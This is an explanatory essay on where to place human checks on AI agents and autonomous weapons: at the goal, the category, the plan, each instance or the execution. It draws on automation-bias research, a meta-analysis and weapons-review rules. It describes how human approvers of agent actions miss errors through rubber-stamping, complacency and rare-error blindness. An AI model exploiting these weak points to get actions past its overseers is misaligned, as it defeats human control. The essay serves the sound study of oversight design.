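# Where to place human oversight of AI agents: at the goal and category, or at each action

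## The stages of a delegated decision and the errors that arise at each

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person can examine, change or stop what the agent does. A manager can settle in advance what an agent may do and then leave it to work, or approve each command before it runs. Armed forces face the same choice, since a commander can approve a class of targets before an attack or each target during it. Which arrangement works better depends on what goes wrong, and that is easier to see when a single delegated job is broken into stages.

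### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that plans work and uses tools to carry it out. It may search files, query a database, send messages or run commands on a computer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that "autonomously plans and acts to accomplish user goals", and excludes AI that merely completes lines of code. A chatbot's user can read its answer before acting on it, but an agent takes many steps in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that these steps come faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

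Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a system S = (M, H, E, U) with a model, a harness, an environment and a delegator (the "user" in the formula). The harness is the software around the model that stores its memory, holds its passwords and shows people approval requests. The environment is whatever the agent's actions change, such as a database. The delegator is the person or institution that supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it. Because approval requests come from the harness, the same model can work under close control in one product and almost none in another.

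### Five stages of one job

In a delegated decision, a person sets the goal, and a machine selects the cases and acts on them. The decision has five stages: the goal, the category definition, the plan, the selection of cases, and the execution.

Suppose a manager gives an agent the goal of removing unused customer accounts. The category definition specifies which accounts count as unused, in this case those that nobody has logged in to for 24 months. The agent then drafts a plan to query the login records, list the matches, rehearse the deletion on a test copy of the database, export the old records to an archive, and delete the accounts from the live database. The query finds 40,000 matching accounts, each of which is an instance of the category. In the last stage, execution, a command deletes each account.

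In practice, the manager may never define "unused". The agent will still apply some unwritten definition, which may change during the job. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had watched agents settle an important technical question in one part of a project, then forget the answer hours later and settle it differently.

A person can check a delegated decision at any stage. In an upstream check, a person decides on the goal, the category, the plan or the agent's permissions before the agent acts on any instance. In a per-instance check, a person decides on one account or one command before the agent acts on it. In an after-the-fact review, a person examines the finished work or a log of what the agent did.

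Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide the sequence more coarsely, into specification, action and inspection. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who gave the supervisor of an automated process five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Planning and teaching happen before the machine starts, monitoring and intervening while it runs, and learning after it stops. They argue that automation undermines the supervisor while the machine is running, because the more it does alone, the less a person can monitor without defeating the purpose of using it.

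### An older model, and the words "select" and "engage"

The influential paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task that people and machines share into information acquisition, information analysis, action selection and action implementation. A machine can take over any of these stages, wholly or partly, while a person does the rest. For one customer account, acquisition is reading the date of the last login, analysis is working out that it was more than 24 months ago, action selection is putting the account on the deletion list, and action implementation is deleting it.

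Weapons policy describes these stages with two verbs, "select" and "engage". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, so to engage is to attack what a person or system has selected. The two vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

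| Stage | Account example | Four-stage model | Weapons term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove unused accounts | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Category definition | No login for 24 months | No counterpart | A class or type of target |
| Plan | Query, rehearse, export, delete | Action selection, for the job as a whole | No counterpart |
| Selection of instances | 40,000 accounts match | Acquisition, analysis and action selection, for each account | Select |
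| Execution | A command deletes each account | Action implementation | Engage |

The gaps in the third column matter. The four-stage model describes how to divide a task once there is a task, and has no separate place for the choice of aim or rule. (Whoever writes the rule does go through the same four steps, of course. A person who settles on 24 months after looking only at login records has already made a mistake in information acquisition.)

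The directive's glossary is unusually exact about the line between a category and an instance. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a particular model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack every tank of a certain model has therefore defined a category, not selected a target. "No login for 24 months" also defines a category. A fixed list of 40,000 account numbers is closer to a selection of particular targets, though a manager who signs off a list that long has hardly looked at anything on it. In July 2026, with an update of the directive pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely conflate the directive's classes of weapon.

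### Three kinds of error

Of the 40,000 accounts, 3,000 belong to customers who never log in because their own software connects to the company's service through an automated interface, using a stored key. These customers may use the service every minute, yet have no logins on record for years. All 3,000 accounts meet the definition of "unused", so an agent that deletes them has followed its instructions exactly. This is a category error, a fault in the goal or the rule that recurs in every instance the rule wrongly covers. Here the fault is in the rule, but it can also be in the goal. If the company has a legal duty to keep these records, deletion is wrong for all 40,000 accounts, whatever the definition of "unused".

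An instance error is a sound rule wrongly applied to one case. Suppose the agent runs in December 2026, and one customer last logged in on 23 November 2025. An old part of the database stores that date as 23-11-25. The 24-month rule is sound, but the agent reads the first number as the year, takes the date to be 25 November 2023, and puts an active customer on the list.

In an execution error, the agent chooses the right case but carries out the action wrongly. The plan called for a rehearsal on a test copy of the database, but the agent enters the live database's address in an otherwise correct command. The command deletes the accounts on the list before anyone has exported their records. Mitchell and colleagues include calling real tools with incorrect parameters among the known failures of agents, along with calling tools that do not exist. Dhanorkar and colleagues list database erasures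 by Replit's coding agent among the irreversible errors that agents have already made.

A faulty plan leads to one of these errors indirectly. If the planned query covers logins on the website but not the phone app, the plan has in effect changed the rule, and the agent puts every customer who uses only the app in the wrong category. If the plan puts the deletion before the export, the agent selects the right accounts but deletes them incorrectly.

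The errors also differ in how many customers they affect. The category error affects 3,000 customers in the same way, while a misread date may affect only one. But instance errors can share a cause. If the agent misreads every date in the old format, hundreds of active customers may end up on the list even though the rule is sound. An execution error can affect a single account, or all of them if the wrong argument is in a command that repeats.

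### What a person can see from each stage

Someone who reviews the goal can ask whether the company should delete anything at all, but doesn't see the accounts, dates or commands.

The 3,000 customers are easiest to protect when the category is defined, because one added condition ("and no traffic through the automated interface") covers all of them. But the reviewer has to think of that condition, and the phrase "no login for 24 months" does not suggest that some customers never log in. A reviewer who only reads the definition and finds it reasonable will probably miss the problem, but asking for a count of matching accounts with recent traffic will reveal it in minutes. No reviewer can catch the misread date at this stage, because the agent has not yet read any dates.

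A person who reads the plan sees steps in a sensible order, including a rehearsal on a test copy. The wrong database address first appears in the command, which the agent may write an hour later. Zhu and Cai state the general limit that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command's argument. This follows from logic and needs no experiment. In practice, people make the problem worse by treating the plan as an accurate record of what the agent then did, as several of the 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. The group was small, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company, but they were experienced programmers who used agents at least weekly. Less practised users are unlikely to be more suspicious.

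The reviewer first sees individual cases at the selection of instances. A typical request might show an account number, a last login in May 2023 and a button marked "delete". For one of the 3,000 customers, this request looks correct and does follow the rule. To object, the reviewer would have to know about the customer's traffic through the automated interface, which the request leaves out, or doubt the rule itself. Even then, rejecting one deletion saves only that customer, and the other 2,999 are protected only if the reviewer can stop the run and get the rule changed.

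The misread date is hard to spot here too. If the request shows only the agent's reading, 25 November 2023, the approver has nothing to compare it with, so the request must also show the original entry, 23-11-25. A per-instance check catches instance errors only when it shows the evidence behind the selection and the approver looks at it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, makes the approver less likely to look.

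At execution, the approver can read the full command, including the address. This is the only stage at which the execution error is visible before it does damage, but the approver may be reviewing thousands of nearly identical commands. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Some harms are not visible in any single command, because a series of calls, each within the agent's permissions, can add up to a result that nobody would have permitted. For example, deletions that are individually defensible can together remove every customer of one reseller.

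Reviewing an agent's actions also takes the overseer's time. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each action in real time, she is back to making every decision herself. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, the check is too coarse to protect a particular piece of confidential information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that people cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Both arguments depend on a high volume of actions, so they have much less force against checking each action of an agent that makes two large payments a day.

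### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussion of these checks instead uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes essentially these definitions, and calls the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. The difference matters when the person does not respond. If the approver is at lunch, an agent that asks "delete this account?" and waits for an answer will leave the account in place, while an agent that announces it will delete the account in 60 seconds unless someone objects will delete it.

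Neither term specifies which stage the human is checking. Baum and Laux point out that the label depends on which decision process one has in mind. In their example, a car waits for its driver to confirm a lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. In the account example, the company can truthfully report a human in the loop if a manager must approve the plan but has no part in the deletions, or if a colleague confirms every deletion but has no part in the rule. Only the manager could question the 24 months before the agent had drawn up a list.

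Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields that gave the human different roles. In aviation, the human was to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide responses that trained the model.

Some writers add a third position, over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance, which combines the earliest and latest points in the sequence. Baum and Laux class setting limits in advance as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, so a manager who writes the 24-month rule and refines it after each run is over the loop in one scheme and on it in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and adds that it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume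 is high. In-the-loop control is strongest only at the stage where approval is required, so mandatory approval of every deletion gives strong control over deletions but weak control over how "unused" is defined.

Whoever places a check therefore has to specify the stage as well as whether the person is a gate or a switch. One person may need an afternoon to review the rule carefully, and that review covers all 40,000 accounts, but the reviewer never sees a command. Approving each deletion puts every command in front of someone, but requires that person's attention 40,000 times. For both weapons and software agents, the question is which errors each placement catches and how much time and attention it takes.

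## How well people catch a machine's errors

Asking a person to approve each deletion protects customers only if that person notices when the agent has picked the wrong account. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing for decades, mostly in pilots, plant operators and doctors. Their results can be used to estimate the catch rate, the share of real errors that a check stops, which is well under half in some of the experiments.

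### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an approver might overlook a doubtful account that the agent was supposed to flag but didn't. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An approver who deletes an active customer's account because the agent proposed it makes this kind of error.

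Complacency means watching a machine too little because it has worked well for a long time. The term overlaps with automation bias, but complacency usually refers to the lapse in attention and automation bias to the decision that follows.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick in a simple flight simulator to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Each student faced 100 such events over eight short flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and assured them that the gauges and map were always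 right.

The aid gave no instruction on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. An accurate instrument was on the screen the whole time. Students with the aid missed 41% of the first six events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

Students still did better with the aid than without it, averaging 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it and made no slips would have scored 88. The real students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but lost almost as many points through slips on events it had announced correctly, so on average they scored less than one point higher than they would have by following it every time.

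The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Evidently, people don't look for a machine's mistakes just because they believe it makes them.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test with a realistic airliner display, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, then had the alert system falsely report a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, they said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

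### Why supervising a machine takes practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes supervisors worse at their job. She was writing about industrial settings such as chemical plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because the process is by then behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be an inexperienced one when the alarm sounds. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they retain little of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the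 skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who steps in suddenly has to make decisions without that knowledge.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

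The last step of her argument relies more on logic than on psychology. A company installs a computer because the computer can decide faster and consider more than a person can. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable.

Some of this applies poorly to AI agents. An approver answers separate requests rather than watching a dial, and the real-time limit does not apply to someone who has an afternoon to compare 100 proposed deletions with the database. Some decisions are also much easier to check than to make. But the loss of skill does carry over, and it threatens upstream checks too. A manager who has never dealt with individual customers is unlikely to know that some of them never log in, and so has no reason to question the 24-month rule.

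Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also point out that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. But much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems. It shows that people lose practice when a machine does the work, but doesn't quite show that supervising the machine weakens their abilities.

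### What happens as the machine takes over more

If Bainbridge was right, people should cope worse with failures as automation increases. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to test this. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*).

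Every experiment in the meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these using the four-stage model, which runs from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work within a stage, took over a later stage, or took over more stages. Working entirely by hand ranked zero. They then ranked the results of each experiment, counting two conditions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant.

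To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of conditions the rankings put in the same order. Without ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of conditions, C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and performance improves with automation except that the middle system does worse than the least automated one. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3. Perfect agreement gives 1 and perfect reversal gives −1.

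| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .509 | Better |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −.337 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Lower |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.242 | Lower |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. All four averages fit the lumberjack pattern, but they show only the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size, so a tau of −.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The results also varied, with situation awareness falling in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, staying the same in four and rising in two.

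"Fails" is also used narrowly here, to mean that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An approver usually has a different problem, because the agent keeps working and proposes something wrong. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness, so the weaker result, −.294, is closer to the approver's case than the −.337.

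The researchers also analysed six experiments in which automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that harm is most likely once the machine selects the action. Their explanation is that people lose awareness of the situation when they no longer choose actions themselves. The −.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same research group ran both. The researchers also looked for a boundary between analysing information and selecting actions only after they had seen the main results.

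If the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action is real, a person who only approves actions is on the wrong side of it. An agent that reports "last login 25 months ago, 9,000 automated requests last week" has analysed the information and left the choice to a person, whereas one that asks "delete this account?" has already chosen. The approver can still refuse, but no longer does the thinking that would have revealed the problem. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in selecting actions wherever they may have to take over. They found no medium degree of automation that avoided the trade-off.

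People may still stay more alert when they make the final decision than when they only watch. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, put 12 pilots in a flight simulator where a computer found and identified targets on the ground. In one condition the computer also fired, and in another the pilot did. Pilots responded faster to warning lights and gauges elsewhere in the cockpit when they decided whether to fire than when the computer handled the whole targeting task. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have stopped a wrong shot, because the computer chose the wrong weapon only once in each automated flight.

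### Do the results hold for experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one of the four, improved in another and did not change in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect. They accepted that the meta-analysis's pattern might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

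*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying degrees of automation. As automation increased, the operators' situation awareness rose, although it had been predicted to fall, and the crews handled failures no worse.

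Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computerised procedures supporting the crew kept working. A good aid should help people deal with a broken valve, so the result does not show what happens when the aid itself is wrong. The situation awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what they were. Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues did concede that their meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators and that its relevance to complex work remains open.

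Both criticisms seem right. The student experiments cannot establish a general law for expert work, nor does the nuclear experiment refute one. The dispute also matters less than it might seem for deciding where to place an approval step, because neither side's main evidence measures how often experts reject wrong advice. The false engine fire does provide evidence on this, and the experts in that case failed to reject the wrong advice.

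Most users of AI are neither experts nor students with a few hours of practice on one narrow task. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that researchers established the classic effects by studying trained operators in bounded domains. It is an open question whether these effects persist, grow or change among untrained users of generative AI.

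### Doctors who check AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people.

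The AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete, but the reason for the pattern probably still applies. To improve on a machine's advice, a person has to know which parts to reject. Someone who is worse at the task than the machine will often reject good advice and keep the bad. As AI improves, more reviewers will be in that position.

Evidence from medicine is more direct, because researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign breast scans to standard categories of suspicion for cancer. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each scan, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions in the main set, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the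 suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

These figures slightly understate how often the radiologists rejected the system's suggestion, because some may have done so and then picked a different wrong category. Even so, a hospital that relied on its junior radiologists to correct this system would have missed most of its errors.

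A trial with a large language model found a smaller loss, but the doctors in it had been trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with bad advice, their scores on those cases dropped by about 23 percentage points. Because the cases were written, the doctors had no patient to talk to who might have said something that exposed the mistake.

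### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors were common in these experiments. The students' aid failed on 12 events out of 100, the radiologists' suggestions were wrong on 30% of the main set, and the doctors in Pakistan got bad advice on half of their cases. Few companies would give an agent that errs this often access to customer accounts. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, which makes each one harder to catch.

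People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but the volunteers had learned that there was usually nothing to find and gave up the search sooner.

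Suppose that reviewers of an agent's decisions behave in the same way. Out of 10,000 decisions, an agent that errs 10% of the time makes 1,000 errors, and the reviewers miss 160. A better agent that errs 1% of the time makes 100 errors, and they miss 30. The better agent still lets less harm through, but reviewing 10,000 decisions now stops 70 errors instead of 840.

Approving a decision differs from searching an image, so the exact percentages will not transfer. People may also look harder when a mistake would hurt a real patient or customer. The direction of the effect is still a reason to treat laboratory catch rates as optimistic. The same effect may have helped the nuclear crews, because their scenarios all involved a valve that stayed open, and after the first one they had good reason to expect another.

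### When people do catch errors

The simplest remedies do little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the same kind of simulator, either alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" in every instruction from the aid did not reduce errors. Telling students that they must check each instruction made no reliable difference either. Students whose training covered errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after the standard training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

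People catch more of a machine's errors when they have independent evidence and look at it before they see the machine's answer. The students without an aid caught 97% of the events that the aided group often missed, because they had only the gauges to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A company could therefore show the approver the login and traffic records, ask for a decision, and only then reveal what the agent proposed.

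This uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators made every decision themselves and then checked the computer, and the system as a whole performed worse with the computer's help than without it. With 40,000 accounts to delete, a company would have time for a full second opinion only on a sample.

Skill helps people catch errors, as the gap between junior and senior radiologists shows, but they need practice to keep it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Similarly, an approver could regularly decide some cases without the agent. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

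Finally, errors have to be common enough for the reviewer to expect them. Bainbridge argues against making the machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A company can instead send reviewers only the cases where errors are likely. Suppose the agent has misread 400 dates in the old format and put 400 active customers on its list of 40,000. A reviewer who goes through the whole list will find an error in one account out of 100. If 2,000 of the listed accounts have dates in that format, a reviewer who checks only those will find an error in one out of five and read a twentieth as many accounts. But someone has to suspect the date format first. This selection would leave out the 3,000 customers who connect through the automated interface unless their dates happened to be in the old format, and even then the reviewer would be looking at the date.

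## Deciding what may be attacked before a weapon is used

Armed forces make several decisions about a weapon long before anyone fires it. Lawyers review it while the state is developing or buying it, senior officials approve it for service, and commanders decide what kinds of target to attack, where, and for how long. Most of these decisions are upstream checks. They matter most for weapons that find their own targets, because there may be no further check after launch.

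### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review every new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, which can include software and tactics. No outside body checks the review, and the state does not have to publish it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews under their own rules.

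Military lawyers usually lead the review, with help from engineers, doctors and the people who test the weapon. They first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot aim it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The lawyers judge the weapon by its expected use, since someone could use almost any weapon unlawfully.

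The answer is fairly stable for an artillery shell, because the blast is much the same in every country, but less stable for a weapon that recognises its own targets. Suppose such a weapon correctly identifies 98% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for tanks. On a desert front with 100 tanks and 20 lorries, it would pick out 98 tanks and, on average, 0.2 lorries. In a town with two tanks and 1,000 lorries, it would pick out about two tanks and ten lorries. A lawyer who would approve the weapon for the desert could hardly approve the same weapon for the town.

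In reality, the error rates would change too. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) gives the example of a system that engineers train to recognise fighters with rifles, but that learns to look for people holding something long and thin. It might then attack civilians carrying umbrellas or crutches. This is an error in the category, and it is hard to review because nobody wrote the faulty rule down. Testers would discover it only if their tests included someone carrying a harmless object of that shape.

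Reviewers can deal with some of this by attaching conditions, such as approving the weapon only for areas without civilians. The protection then depends on commanders knowing and following those conditions.

A software update can change which objects a weapon recognises, and a system that keeps learning after delivery can change without anyone deciding that it should. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but sets no threshold for when a modified weapon becomes new. A cautious state would repeat the review whenever a change affected how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. If the software changed every few weeks, the state would need a standing team of reviewers and testers rather than a single report.

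Networks make it difficult to say what the lawyers should review. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari describes sensors, analytical software and weapons that work together in changing combinations. One sensor may detect a possible target and another confirm it, and the choice of weapon may depend on the circumstances. The combination that carries out the attack may not exist until that moment, in which case no lawyer can have reviewed it as a whole. Sari adds that a new United Nations definition of autonomous weapons depends on what a combination of components can do. States might therefore have to review non-weapon equipment merely because it could supply information to a weapon.

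### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense adds its own check through Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive's central rule requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum level and does not require a person to approve each target.

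Its requirements depend largely on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects and engages its own targets counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A sophisticated weapon can still be semi-autonomous. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator chose the target.

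A missile crew might be ordered to destroy a particular tank, the six tanks now waiting at a river crossing, or any tank of a certain model in the valley. A weapon that can carry out only the first two orders is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the targets, singly or as a group. A weapon that can carry out the third is autonomous, because the person has specified only a category of target.

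The order about the river crossing does not guarantee that the missile will attack only the six tanks the operator selected. Some missiles begin to search for their target only after launch, when they get close. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the search begins. If the six tanks leave and another column arrives while the missile is in the air, the missile may attack that column. The operator's selection therefore holds only as long as the tanks stay put, and a longer flight makes the weapon behave more like one that received the order about the valley.

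Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for further input. They also need a legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon.

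Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The directive deals with updates more explicitly than Article 36 does. An approved weapon must go back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

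This arrangement is good at stopping a badly conceived type of weapon, but the officials don't review individual missions. They can require that a weapon obey limits on area and time, but a commander will choose those limits. Software that only recommends targets to people, such as Israel's Lavender, isn't a weapon, so it generally falls outside the definitions.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on The Washington Post.

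### How armed forces choose targets

NATO and its members plan attacks in a cycle with six phases. The phase names vary a little between armed forces, but the decisions are much the same.

| Phase | What people decide | What they are checking |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | What the operation should achieve and avoid | Goal |
| Target development | Which kinds of target matter, then which particular targets are lawful and useful | Category, then instances |
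| Capabilities analysis | Which weapons would work, and with what harm to civilians | Plan |
| Commander's decision and assignment | Which targets to attack and which unit will do it | Instances and plan |
| Mission planning and execution | Route, timing, last checks and release | Plan, instance and execution |
| Assessment | Whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it | After-the-fact review |

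Suppose a government wants to stop supplies from reaching an enemy force. The commander's staff might choose bridges and fuel depots as target categories, then study particular bridges. They remove any that appear on a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and religious sites. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how forces may use violence, might require a general's approval for any attack likely to kill civilians. The staff might also forbid attacks on one bridge during the day, when civilians use it, or confine all attacks to the east bank.

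These restrictions are especially important for a weapon that searches for its own targets. Suppose, as before, that the weapon mistakes 1% of lorries for tanks, and that six lorries an hour drive through the area it is searching. In half an hour it will see three lorries and make an expected 0.03 mistakes. In 24 hours it will see 144 lorries and make an expected 1.44 mistakes. A time limit also stops the weapon before the planners' information is out of date. If they saw no civilians in the area an hour ago, that is useful evidence about the next half hour but poor evidence about tomorrow.

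Some target categories also stay accurate for longer than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while the soldiers are using it. If planners approve "buses that carry troops" in the morning, a particular bus may no longer be a lawful target by the afternoon, even if the category is right. A tank does not change in this way, though its crew may surrender.

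The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. Whether a soldier is a lawful target can change in seconds, too quickly for any advance approval to account for.

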